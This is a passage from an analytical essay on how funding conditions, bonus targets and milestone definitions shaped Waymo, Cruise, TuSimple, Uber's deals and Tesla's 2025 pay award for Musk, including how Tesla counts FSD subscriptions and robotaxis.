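| Waymo, San Diego and Tampa, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | People admitted gradually after signing up |
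| Waymo, San Diego and Tampa, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Anyone |

Waymo was right to drop the requirement that its cars be driverless when it launched its service in 2018, because keeping the safety drivers protected passengers and other road users. Tesla also put a human monitor aboard when it started its robotaxi service in 2025. But Waymo's launch was poor evidence of how close the company was to a driverless service, which took another 22 months.

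The service has since grown substantially. Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) that it operated in 14 cities in early September 2026. Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas that same week in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), perhaps because he grouped neighbouring cities differently. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, its total would have reached about 320 million miles by the end of September.

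The most reliable ride figures come from California, where companies report them to the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses taxi-like services. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses these reports to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September 2026. The national figure must be higher. Herger's title raises the possibility of 4 million trips a month, or roughly 920,000 a week, but Waymo does not disclose its fleet sizes.

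Whether Waymo grew in California between the second and third quarters of 2026 depends on the measure. Its mileage rose by 18% to 33.3 million, while its rides fell by 3%. Cars with no rider aboard drove 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. These figures imply that empty cars accounted for about 85% of the increase in mileage. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that they were still badly distributed after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. None of these explanations involves deliberately inflating the total, but a company with a bonus or an investment that depended on driverless miles could do so by sending out empty cars.

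The size of the service area is an even weaker measure. The area covered by Waymo's reports to the CPUC grew from 1,796 to 6,298 census tracts in one quarter, after the agency approved an expansion. Hubbard calls this "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth", since the public data do not show where the rides took place.

### SoftBank's $1.35 billion condition

Most of the SoftBank Vision Fund's investment in Cruise depended on the definition of readiness. In May 2018 the fund, a technology investment fund run by the Japanese company SoftBank, agreed to invest $2.25 billion in two tranches. General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a notice to American securities regulators, sets out the terms. The fund would pay $0.9 billion at the start for 10.9% of Cruise, and another $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". The whole investment would buy 19.6% of the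 company, which was valued at $11.5 billion. GM said in *SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise* (2018) that it expected this money and its own to fund Cruise's progress to commercial service at scale, beginning in 2019.

SoftBank held back $1.35 billion, 60% of the money, so it could lose only $0.9 billion if Cruise never produced a usable car. The first tranche was also protected by a 7% annual dividend on SoftBank's shares and the right to get its money back before GM got anything if GM sold or wound up Cruise. SoftBank could also nominate a director, subject to regulatory approval, which would give it a better view of Cruise's progress than outsiders had.

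As GM summarised it, the condition was vague. The summary specifies no crash rate, number of cars or deadline, and does not identify who would decide whether the cars were ready. The full agreement may have been more precise, but the condition as summarised left room for Cruise and SoftBank to disagree about whether the $1.35 billion was due.

Cruise put off its 2019 launch because of safety and regulatory concerns (Demaitre, 2022, *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*), and SoftBank's second tranche stayed unpaid for more than two years after the planned launch date. This counts against the simple explanation that the promise of money made the engineers reckless. However, Cruise had raised $2.75 billion from other sources by April 2021, so a missed milestone did not threaten its survival.

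On 1 February 2022 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and interim chief executive, announced that members of the public could sign up for driverless rides in San Francisco. He wrote that SoftBank had agreed to pay the second tranche "when we started operating fully driverless cars" and that "we've officially hit that milestone!" Vogt had taken his own first driverless ride three months earlier.

Operating driverless cars is an easier condition to meet than being ready for commercial deployment. Cruise was giving driverless rides but could not yet legally charge for them. Engadget's *GM to buy out SoftBank's stake in Cruise self-driving unit* reported that in March the company could charge passengers only if a human driver was at the wheel, and that the CPUC was still considering its application for paid driverless service. A car can be ready before its permits are approved, but Cruise had judged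 its own readiness before the regulator did.

SoftBank never paid the $1.35 billion it had committed to Cruise. On 17 March 2022, GM agreed to buy SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and to invest the $1.35 billion itself, according to its regulatory filing (General Motors, 2022). *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* (Hope, 2022) describes GM's investment as replacing SoftBank's commitment. The sale brought SoftBank more than double the $0.9 billion it had invested less than four years earlier, a return of about 25% a year, although Cruise had barely begun to carry the public.

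SoftBank may have left for reasons that had little to do with the cars. A large sale of another of its companies had just fallen through, and its chief executive had said in February that SoftBank would sell many of its assets. Hetzner (2022), in *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*, links the deal to GM's desire for closer control of Cruise, whose previous chief executive, Dan Ammann, had left in December after reportedly pursuing a stock-market listing against GM's wishes.

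Still, unlike a single payment in 2018, the condition let SoftBank reconsider after nearly four years of evidence, before it committed the larger sum. GM took over that commitment and most of the remaining risk.

GM changed the pay of Cruise's staff the next day. Until then, their stock awards vested only if they stayed for the required time and Cruise went through an event such as a listing or sale. GM dropped the second condition and agreed to fund regular purchases of the shares at their current estimated value. The scheme covered awards worth about $4 billion. The change made Cruise's pay more like Google's old bonus plan, since engineers could now get cash based on an estimate of the company's future while it was still losing money. GM sensibly wanted to compete for engineers with companies whose shares they could sell at any time.

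### From paid rides to the October 2023 crash

Cruise got its permit in June 2022 and began charging for driverless rides, at first with about 30 cars, late at night and in quieter parts of San Francisco. By the end of the year it had also started in Austin and Phoenix. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in the city at the California DMV's request.

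A crash on 2 October 2023 ended this expansion. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise published a summary of the conclusions of Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the crash, but that the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to pull over after a side collision and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

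Counting driverless miles was unlikely to reveal this fault, because few drivers ever have a pedestrian thrown in front of them. According to Exponent, the first impact was unavoidable. But a larger fleet encounters rare events sooner, so Cruise's rapid expansion shortened the time it had to find such faults in simulation or on a test track before they appeared in traffic.

Cruise's briefings to officials after the crash did more damage to the company than the software fault. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM had hired to investigate, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The firm found that by the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In most of those meetings, nobody from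 Cruise explained the dragging aloud. Employees played, or tried to play, a 45-second video and waited for questions, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that their car had caused the first collision. They emphasised the other driver's role and never showed journalists the full video. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence showed an intention to mislead them.

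That finding carries limited weight. The firm's clients were the companies under investigation, it did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission makes the charitable reading harder to accept, although it does not directly contradict what Quinn Emanuel found about the meetings, because it concerned a written report.

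The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driving nationwide. Vogt and other senior managers left. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the securities regulator were investigating, and that Cruise had offered California $75,000 to settle allegations that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. Cruise had spent billions of dollars, and losing its permits mattered far more than fines of this size.

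### Human help outside the car

In November 2023, while Cruise's cars were off the road, The New York Times reported that Cruise staff had intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and Cruise told CNBC that a session began about every four to five miles. Cruise said many sessions ended without the human doing anything, because the car had requested help early and then turned out not to need it.

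Remote assistants generally answer queries from a car's software or suggest a path but do not steer, so the car still counts as driverless. A count of driverless rides does not show how often assistants help. A launch can therefore look the same to a passenger whether the car needs help once a month or ten times an hour, even though the cost and the maturity of the software are very different.

Hubbard puts Waymo's rate in California at 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 204 miles. Cruise appears to have needed help 40 to 50 times as often. This probably overstates the gap, because Waymo's figure covers only stops, while Cruise's covered every session, including those that began while the car was moving. Waymo's figure is also three years more recent. Even so, the different definitions are unlikely to explain all of a fortyfold difference.

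Waymo's rate of stops needing human help was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, so the number of stops rose with mileage. The third-quarter total was 161,824, or about 1,760 a day. A service can operate with even this much help if the assistants respond quickly and the cars stop somewhere safe.

### How GM paid its executives for Cruise

GM's annual proxy statements, which describe executive pay to shareholders, show no bonus for launching Cruise by a certain date. But they show that for several years executives could get credit for Cruise's growth, while the main profit measure in their bonuses excluded Cruise's losses.

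In 2022, half of the target annual bonus for Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, depended on operating profit excluding Cruise, and a quarter depended on strategic goals that the board's pay committee scored at its discretion. Barra scored 30 points on those goals against a target of 25. GM said the results the committee considered included its larger stake in Cruise, Cruise's growth in San Francisco and Cruise having "quickly entered Austin and Phoenix markets". The committee was giving credit for speed a year before the crash. According to General Motors' *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), the committee had credited the chief financial officer for 2021 with buying out SoftBank, although GM did not sign that deal until March 2022.

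All 30 of Barra's strategic points were worth $1.26 million, out of total pay of about $27.9 million, and Cruise was one of many items they covered. A fraction of $1.26 million is unlikely to have determined how fast Cruise expanded.

Leaving out Cruise's losses mattered more. For 2023, General Motors' *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) reports a profit of $15.1 billion for bonus purposes, against a target of $14.4 billion. Including Cruise would have reduced that profit to $12.4 billion and, on the same payment scale, lowered Barra's $5.25 million bonus by about $1.4 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the committee would presumably have set a lower target if it had meant to count Cruise. But executives have little reason to ask whether a project is spending too much when its losses are excluded from their bonus calculations. In the year of the crash, Barra received exactly her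 target score for strategic goals, and the published list of her achievements did not mention Cruise.

General Motors' *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) explains that GM added Cruise to the profit measure in its 2024 bonus plan to make managers more accountable for Cruise's finances. A new goal for automated driving made up 5% of the target bonus, and the committee capped the payment for it because of Cruise's difficulties. The goal covered launches of GM's driver-assistance system, work on a safer driverless system, and technology sharing within the company. GM met two of the three parts, which earned Barra about $140,000 before an adjustment for individual performance.

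The new profit measure also reversed the incentive. Near the 2024 target, an extra $1 billion of profit added roughly $670,000 to Barra's bonus, whether it came from selling more trucks or from spending less on Cruise. GM listed lower spending on Cruise among the reasons for its good result. In December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business, and S&P Global quotes GM as saying that a robotaxi service would need much more time and money "beyond the $10 billion we have already invested". The bonus is a poor explanation for that decision, since GM had plenty of other reasons to stop after spending $10 billion and losing its permits in its main market.

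The same proxy statement has a clearer example of a target going wrong. GM had planned to tie a quarter of the 2024 bonus to the number of electric vehicles it produced. Demand grew more slowly than expected, but the factories were still on course to beat the target. The committee concluded that continuing would destroy value and create a "perverse incentive" to build cars nobody had ordered. In the second quarter it replaced the volume target with one for profit margin. This was good judgement, but a committee that can change a target halfway through the year could also rescue a bonus that executives were about to miss.

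### TuSimple's empty truck

A company that launches a ride service commits to continuing it, but TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks in the United States and China, chose a milestone that it needed to reach only once. It had told investors that it would complete a run with nobody aboard before the end of 2021. By Demaitre's figures, it had raised about $1.1 billion in a stock-market listing that April.

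On the night of 22 December, a TuSimple truck drove about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix, on city streets and the highway, with an empty cab and no human takeover. One company vehicle went ahead to look for hazards, another followed the truck, and police cars drove behind them.

This was a real achievement, and harder than Otto's beer delivery, which had a driver aboard. But a truck nowhere near ready for service could also have done it. A truck that needs help once every 500 miles has an 85% chance of completing 80 miles without any. If a company ran 100 such trips a day, its trucks would need help about 16 times a day, with nobody in the cab to give it. TuSimple could also choose the night, the weather and the route, and wait until the vehicle in front reported a clear road.

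TuSimple repeated the run several times over the following weeks, which strengthened the evidence. In April 2022, one of its trucks swerved across a highway in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. When the safety driver aboard switched the system on, it carried out a steering command that was more than two minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, but software that acts on an outdated command has a design fault.

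TuSimple did not turn its demonstration into a driverless freight business in the United States. In October 2022 its board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, during an investigation into the company's dealings with a Chinese-backed truck start-up. TuSimple left the Nasdaq stock exchange in early 2024 and closed its American operations. It later renamed itself CreateAI and turned to animation and video games. Disputes over its management and its links to China may explain this outcome better than the state of its software, so the case does not clearly show that demonstrations fail to lead to commercial service. Still, investors who took the empty cab as a sign that commercial service was near were wrong.

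### Uber's conditional investments

Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and has since invested in other developers, often with conditions. In July 2025 it announced plans to put at least 20,000 Lucid cars driven by Nuro's software on its network over six years. It promised to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the two companies, and some of Nuro's money depended on development and commercial milestones. In February 2026 it offered the British developer Wayve up to $300 million on top of a $1.2 billion funding round, to be paid as Wayve's robotaxis entered service with Uber. A month later it agreed to invest up to $1.25 billion in the carmaker Rivian by 2031. About $300 million was to come at the start, and the rest depended on Rivian reaching self-driving milestones by set dates.

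The announcements did not include the technical tests or name an independent body to judge them, and in that respect they are no better than the summary of SoftBank's contract with Cruise. In the Rivian deal, Uber holds back about 76% of the maximum, a larger share than SoftBank did with Cruise, so much may depend on how the contract defines each milestone.

Uber has one advantage over SoftBank in judging whether a service works. It plans to carry passengers in these cars, and its own app will record whether they arrive, how long they take and how often riders complain. A developer would struggle to persuade Uber that a service was working if Uber's customers were stranded. These records are less useful for judging the risk of rare, serious crashes, which would not appear in a few months of rides. Uber also has its own reasons to want an early launch, so a funding condition based on the number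 of cars or cities in service could push both Uber and the developer toward launching early.

### Why Waymo lasted and Cruise did not

Crude milestones evidently do not prevent a good product. Waymo's founding targets, the 100,000 miles and the ten routes, were at least as crude as any of those above. The company now sells hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, and in its own studies its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

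Waymo expanded more slowly than Cruise after reaching a milestone. It began charging passengers in 2018 but kept its safety drivers, then spent nearly two years preparing to offer driverless rides to everyone in one suburban area. It did not sell driverless rides in a second city, San Francisco, until August 2023. Cruise began in San Francisco, which is much harder to drive in than Waymo's suburb, and was operating in three cities within about a year of its first driverless ride. Waymo has also been willing to scale back, and in 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months, giving up some growth.

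Waymo was also more open than Cruise. Although it was secretive about its fleets, it published the mileage that the IIHS needed to check its safety, and Cruise did not. After its worst crash, Cruise also left regulators to work out from a video that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Two companies are too few to show that Waymo succeeded because it was slower and more candid. Waymo began four years before Cruise and had a parent that was willing to keep funding it. Cruise also had bad luck, since its worst crash began with a human driver's mistake. Nobody can say what a Waymo car would have done if the pedestrian had landed in front of it. GM might have closed Cruise anyway because of the cost.

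The evidence is stronger that Cruise's incomplete account to the DMV contributed to the suspension. The DMV's order concerned both the safety of the cars and what Cruise had told the agency, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". A fuller account on the morning of 3 October might well have let Cruise keep its permits, or at least shortened the suspension. No funding condition or bonus that GM has disclosed rewarded anyone at Cruise for giving a fuller account.

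## Tesla's 2025 pay award and the counting of subscriptions and robotaxis

Cruise's progress affected only a small part of Mary Barra's pay at GM. Tesla has offered its chief executive, Elon Musk, a far larger reward that depends partly on automated driving. On 3 September 2025 the board granted him 423,743,904 shares, which he can keep only if the company reaches a series of milestones. Shareholders approved the award on 6 November by 77% to 23%, according to Tesla's notice of the result. Meridian (2025), a pay consultancy, puts the maximum award at 12% of Tesla's voting shares.

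The two driving milestones are a million robotaxis in commercial operation and 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driving software Tesla sells for customers' own cars. Despite the name, FSD requires active supervision and does not make a car autonomous, as Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) explains. Tesla now sells it as FSD (Supervised).

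### Twelve tranches and twelve operational milestones

The award has twelve equal tranches of about 35.3 million shares, according to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an April 2026 amendment to its annual report. Each tranche has a market-value condition and an operational one. For the first, Tesla must be worth $2 trillion and have reached any one of twelve operational milestones. For the second, it must be worth $2.5 trillion and have reached any two. The twelfth requires $8.5 trillion and all twelve milestones. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion when the board made the award.

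Musk can reach the operational goals in any order, and meeting a profit goal counts as much as meeting the goal of a million robotaxis. Summaries often wrongly tie each operational goal to a particular tranche.

| Operational milestone | Where Tesla stood | Does it require driverless cars? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles delivered | 10.2 million, third quarter of 2026 | No |
| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | 1.74 million, third quarter of 2026 | No |
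| 1 million robots delivered | None at the time of the award | No |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | A small number without a monitor, early 2026 | Yes |
| Adjusted profit of $50 billion in a year | $13 billion at the time of the award | No |
| Adjusted profit of $80, $130, $210 and $300 billion (four milestones) | As above | Not formally |
| Adjusted profit of $400 billion in three separate years (three milestones) | As above | Not formally |

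Adjusted profit here means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and stock-based pay, with gains and losses on digital assets also left out.

The first tranche would be worth about $7 billion at a market value of $2 trillion. Tesla had 3.75 billion shares in January 2026, so that market value would mean a price of about $533 a share. Tesla deducts $334.09 for each share Musk receives, which would leave about $199 on each of the tranche's 35.3 million shares. All twelve tranches would be worth about $820 billion at a market value of $8.5 trillion.

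Several terms protect shareholders from paying for a brief success. Tesla averages its market value over both six months and 30 days, so a sudden jump in the share price is not enough. Musk can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, but to own them outright he must stay in a senior role until at least 2033. For the last two tranches, he must also develop a succession plan that the disinterested directors approve.

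Other terms are looser. If someone takes over Tesla, Musk can earn the remaining shares on market value alone. Some product goals are also subject to "deemed achievement", which means Tesla may in certain circumstances treat a goal as met when it has not been. The filing links this provision to a one-year average of market value but does not specify the circumstances.

### What counts as FSD, a subscription and a robotaxi

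According to Gulf News' *Tesla*, the award defines FSD, whatever Tesla calls it, as an advanced driving system capable of "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". The words "or similar" cover software that needs human supervision, and "specified driving conditions" could cover a system that works only on motorways. Tesla's own reports make clear that supervised software counts. Since January 2026 it has published a count of FSD subscriptions that follows the award, and the customers in that count use supervised software.

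Tesla also counts upfront purchases of FSD as subscriptions. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, found the rule in a footnote to Tesla's letter to shareholders for the third quarter of 2026. The count "includes both upfront payment and monthly subscriptions" and excludes only free trials. Someone who paid up to $15,000 for FSD years ago counts as an active subscriber while the car is active, apparently even if the driver has stopped using FSD. Many of these buyers paid because Tesla promised unsupervised driving, which it has not yet delivered.

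Tesla's filing gives averaging periods for market value and profit, but none for subscriptions, and leaves such details to the full award agreement. If a count on a single day were enough, Tesla could reach the target by selling one month of FSD for a dollar, even if most of the new subscribers left at the first renewal. An average over several months would be harder to inflate this way, because the subscribers would have to renew at least once.

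The definition of a robotaxi is much stricter. It appears in Law Insider's *Robotaxi definition*, an entry in a database of contract clauses. The entry does not name the contract, but it is almost certainly the award, because the clause mentions FSD and the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat car with no steering wheel. To qualify, a vehicle must use FSD and offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle", so a car with a safety driver at the wheel does not count.

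A car with a human monitor in the passenger seat is harder to classify. The monitor may be able to stop the car but is not obviously its driver, and the definition does not mention monitors. Tesla also includes robotaxis in its count of vehicles delivered, where it calls them "unsupervised Robotaxis". This may mean that it intends the stricter reading, although the word "unsupervised" would be unnecessary if every robotaxi were unsupervised by definition.

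A car that gets remote help still counts, because the remote operator is not in the vehicle. Tesla (2026) told California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, that basing remote operators in the United States helps to "ensure reliability for safety-critical interventions". A million robotaxis could therefore meet the milestone while depending heavily on remote operators, as Cruise's cars did. The milestone also sets no minimum number of rides per car.

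A robotaxi that Tesla builds and keeps counts towards both the target of 20 million vehicles and the target of one million robotaxis. It might also count as an FSD subscription, since InsideEVs notes that Tesla has not made clear whether the subscription figure covers cars in its own fleet. The overlap would be small, because a million robotaxis are 5% of the vehicle target and 10% of the subscription target.

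### From 1.1 million subscriptions to 1.74 million

Tesla first disclosed the number of FSD subscriptions in January 2026 and has updated it every quarter since. Lambert collected the figures. EVwire (2026) attributes the quarterly updates to the pay award.

| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions | Increase over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.04 million | n/a |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.10 million | 60,000 |
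| First quarter of 2026 | 1.28 million | 180,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.48 million | 200,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.74 million | 260,000 |

Musk said at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026 that more than 1.7 million customers had paid for FSD. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉FSD全球付费用户达170万，已经接近实现“睡一觉就到目的地* (2026), a Chinese news item on the meeting, compares this with about 400,000 in 2021. Musk also told shareholders that Tesla was very close to letting customers sleep in the car until they arrived, which implies that they could not yet do so. He had earlier predicted that Tesla's cars would need no driver oversight by the second quarter of 2020, according to *Tesla Robotaxi* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

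The totals combine customers who bought FSD upfront with those who pay monthly. *Tesla Reveals Active FSD Subscriptions Globally For First Time* (Shaikh, 2026) reported that Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said in late January 2026 that more than 70% of nearly 1.1 million paid customers had bought it upfront. At most about 330,000 people were therefore paying monthly at the end of 2025. By the middle of 2026, according to InsideEVs, 55% of the 1.48 million (about 814,000) had bought it outright and 45% (about 666,000) were paying monthly.

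The number of monthly subscribers therefore at least doubled in six months, and this growth accounted for almost 90% of the total increase. Tesla's letter for the third quarter does not separate monthly subscribers from upfront buyers. If the number of upfront buyers stayed at about 814,000, roughly 926,000 people were paying monthly by then. In that case, Tesla would have had a little over half as many subscriptions, in the ordinary sense of the word, as it reported. But the recent growth cannot come from relabelling old customers, because they were already in the count.

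New cars are another source of growth. About 55% of North American deliveries in the second quarter of 2026 came with an FSD subscription, and more than 75% in the third. EVwire considers this share a better sign of demand than total subscriptions, and called the second-quarter result the strongest signal yet from the software business. Tesla has not defined the share precisely, and InsideEVs could not tell whether the 55% included buyers on a 30-day free trial. If it did, a buyer could raise the share on the day of delivery without ever paying for FSD or being counted as an active subscriber.

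Musk has until September 2035 to reach 10 million subscriptions. If Tesla keeps adding 260,000 a quarter, it will reach the target in the second half of 2034, about a year before the deadline. If the count instead grows by 67% a year, as it did in the year to September 2026, Tesla will get there early in 2030. Neither projection assumes that the software will become good enough to drive unsupervised, which would presumably attract many more customers.

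### The end of one-time purchases

On 14 January 2026, about ten weeks after shareholders approved the award, Musk announced that Tesla would stop selling FSD for a one-time payment after 14 February. Until then customers could pay $8,000 once or $99 a month. Tesla has since ended one-time sales in most markets, so almost all new customers are monthly subscribers.

The switch probably helps Musk reach the target. Monthly payments take nearly seven years to add up to $8,000, so offering only the subscription will probably win over some buyers who would have been put off by the higher price. The quarterly increase in subscriptions tripled at the time of the change and has grown since.

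The size of the effect is unclear. Anyone who wanted FSD for $99 a month could already subscribe before February. Tesla was also expanding FSD to new countries, and by June 2026 it sold FSD in twelve. The Driven (2026) reported in January that Musk hoped for approval within weeks in Europe and China, both large markets. The faster growth could also reflect better software. The quarterly totals do not separate these causes from the change in how Tesla charged for FSD.

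Some commentators have suggested that Tesla made the change because of the award, but no published document or testimony shows that the pay target influenced the decision. Finviz's *Is Elon Musk's Move To Offer FSD As Subscription-Only Service* (2026) raises the possibility by asking whether there was more to the decision than was apparent. Musk gave no reason for the change, and its timing is consistent with the suggestion.

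The counting rule is evidence against the suggestion. An upfront buyer counts as one active subscription, as a monthly customer does, but cannot cancel the following month. If Musk had cared only about the target, he would have wanted Tesla to offer both options. Tesla also had other reasons to move to subscriptions. They bring in recurring revenue, and Electrek argues that they reduce Tesla's legal exposure, because people who pay monthly for a product labelled "Supervised" cannot easily claim that Tesla sold them a self-driving car. These reasons seem sufficient without the pay award, though Musk may well have noticed that the change would help him.

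### Robotaxis in Austin and chauffeured rides in California

Tesla has made much less progress towards a million robotaxis. It launched its ride service in Austin in June 2025 with human monitors aboard. In January 2026 it began running a few cars there without a driver or monitor, according to CBT News' *Tesla begins limited driverless Robotaxi service in Austin*, which notes that the service was small and behind those of competitors. To reach the milestone by September 2035, Tesla would have to add an average of more than 110,000 such cars a year.

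In California, Tesla's customers book rides through the same service, but a safety driver sits at the wheel and uses FSD (Supervised), according to a Tesla notice to customers described in Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025). Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service* call the vehicle an "L2 vehicle", short for Level 2, the industry's term for systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. The car should not count towards the million because it has a human driver, even though a passenger might call the trip a robotaxi ride.

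In its filing with the CPUC, Tesla agreed with the ride company Lyft that Level 2 cars should remain outside California's programmes for automated vehicles. Its legal argument is reasonable, since state law does not class such cars as autonomous. But Waymo's quarterly figures on rides, empty miles and remote help come from those programmes, so Tesla's California rides would probably not give outsiders comparable data.

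By mid-2026, Tesla customers had driven nearly 12 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), about 44 times as many as Waymo had driven without a human driver. The total exceeds the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires for a fairly precise death rate. But that rate would describe the software and an attentive human together, and much of the mileage comes from software versions that Tesla has since replaced.

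Crash data for Tesla's driverless cars are far weaker than for Waymo's, the only cars for which the IIHS had the mileage to calculate a crash rate. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into nearly 3 million Teslas after a number of safety mishaps, InsideEVs reports. Those are customers' cars, which a human was responsible for driving, so the investigation is not direct evidence about the Austin service.

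None of the twelve operational milestones mentions crashes or injuries. A serious crash could still cost Musk money if it led regulators to stop the service or investors to sell their shares, but a series of minor crashes might not prompt either response.

### How much Musk could earn without driverless cars

Musk could earn eleven of the twelve tranches without a single driverless car, because only the twelfth requires all the operational milestones, including the million robotaxis. But those eleven tranches also require a market value of $7.5 trillion and repeated annual profits of $400 billion. Tesla is very unlikely to reach those figures by selling cars that need a human driver, unless its robots succeed on an enormous scale.

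The first two tranches are more realistic. Tesla delivered 480,126 vehicles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would pass 20 million total deliveries near the end of 2031. It could also reach 10 million FSD subscriptions with supervised software. These two milestones would satisfy the operational conditions for the first two tranches, and Musk would earn both tranches if Tesla's market value also reached $2.5 trillion. On the January 2026 share count, the two tranches would then be worth about $23 billion.

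A profit of $50 billion would satisfy the condition for a third tranche. That is almost four times the starting level and would be a remarkable result for a car company, but it does not depend on any particular technology.

The market-value condition makes the award harder to earn than the operational conditions alone would. Investors would probably not value Tesla at $2.5 trillion if they thought it would never have driverless cars. But they only have to expect such cars, as Google's valuation of its car project did in 2015. Tesla's shares rose 4.2% after its announcement about its driverless cars in Austin. On a market value of $1 trillion, that would be an increase of $42 billion for a service with a handful of cars. Musk can therefore raise the market value by persuading investors that autonomy is near, and meet the operational conditions with products that are not autonomous.

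### The board's case

Tesla's board emphasises that Musk gets nothing for modest results. He has no salary, and Tesla told shareholders on its campaign page for the vote that he "earns nothing" unless he meets both the market-value and the operational milestones. The company's value would have to double before he earned any shares. If he earned only the first two tranches, he would receive about $23 billion, after other investors had gained well over $1 trillion.

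Tesla (2025) also pointed to its record when ISS and Glass Lewis, two advisers to institutional investors, opposed the award. Its market value had risen twentyfold between March 2018 and August 2025, the period covered by Musk's previous award, which also combined market-value and operational conditions. This shows that very hard targets can be met and that investors did well while Musk pursued them, but not that the award caused the growth. Musk already owned a large part of Tesla and would have gained a great deal from the same rise without the award.

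Subscriptions have an advantage over miles or demonstrations as a milestone because customers have to pay for them. Kalanick's engineers could not have met a subscription target with one good run on a quiet highway. Tesla's subscription terms for Ireland let customers cancel at any time, effective at the end of the month, so anyone who finds FSD useless can quickly leave the count.

Cancellations can also limit the total. If Tesla signs up 100,000 new subscribers every month and 2% of existing subscribers cancel each month, the count levels off at 100,000 / 0.02, or 5 million, where cancellations equal new subscriptions. To reach 10 million, Tesla would have to cut cancellations to below 1% a month or attract more customers, and the most natural way to do either is to improve the software. This incentive does not apply to the roughly 814,000 people who paid upfront, because they have nothing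 to cancel.

### The critics' case

Tesla could also gain subscribers by cutting the price. Suppose 5 million people would pay $99 a month for FSD, and 10 million would pay $40. The lower price would reduce monthly revenue from $495 million to $400 million, but it would double subscriptions and meet the milestone. Tesla could also include several months of FSD in the price of every new car, which would probably count as a paid subscription even if the buyer never turned it on.

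The market-value condition would do little to prevent this. In the example, Tesla gives up about $1.1 billion of revenue a year. If investors valued that loss at 30 times its annual amount, Tesla's market value would fall by about $34 billion, less than 2% of the $2 trillion it needs for the first tranche. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a discount was meant to reach the target, because each extra copy of the software costs Tesla little and a low price could be good business.

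Before the vote, Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees New York State's pension fund, raised a broader objection in *Remarks by New York State Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli* (2025), telling investors that the award gave the board undue discretion and had "no clear, verifiable metrics". The second claim is too strong, because anyone can check Tesla's market value, and auditors examine the accounts from which it calculates its profit. DiNapoli has a better case on the product goals, because much depends on what "active", "similar functionality" and "commercial operation" mean, and Tesla's own directors certify the result.

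Glass Lewis (2025) recommended a vote against the award for a different reason, calling it "excessively dilutive". Every share Musk receives reduces the other shareholders' portion of the company, even if Tesla counts subscriptions accurately.

DiNapoli's concern about discretion is stronger because few investors could challenge a doubtful decision in court. Under Tesla's rules, a shareholder must own 3% of the company, a stake worth about $30 billion at the time, to sue directors on the company's behalf. By DiNapoli's count, only Musk and three large investment firms qualified. His proposal to remove the threshold failed at the meeting where shareholders approved the award.

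## What research on incentive pay predicts, and how milestones can be designed

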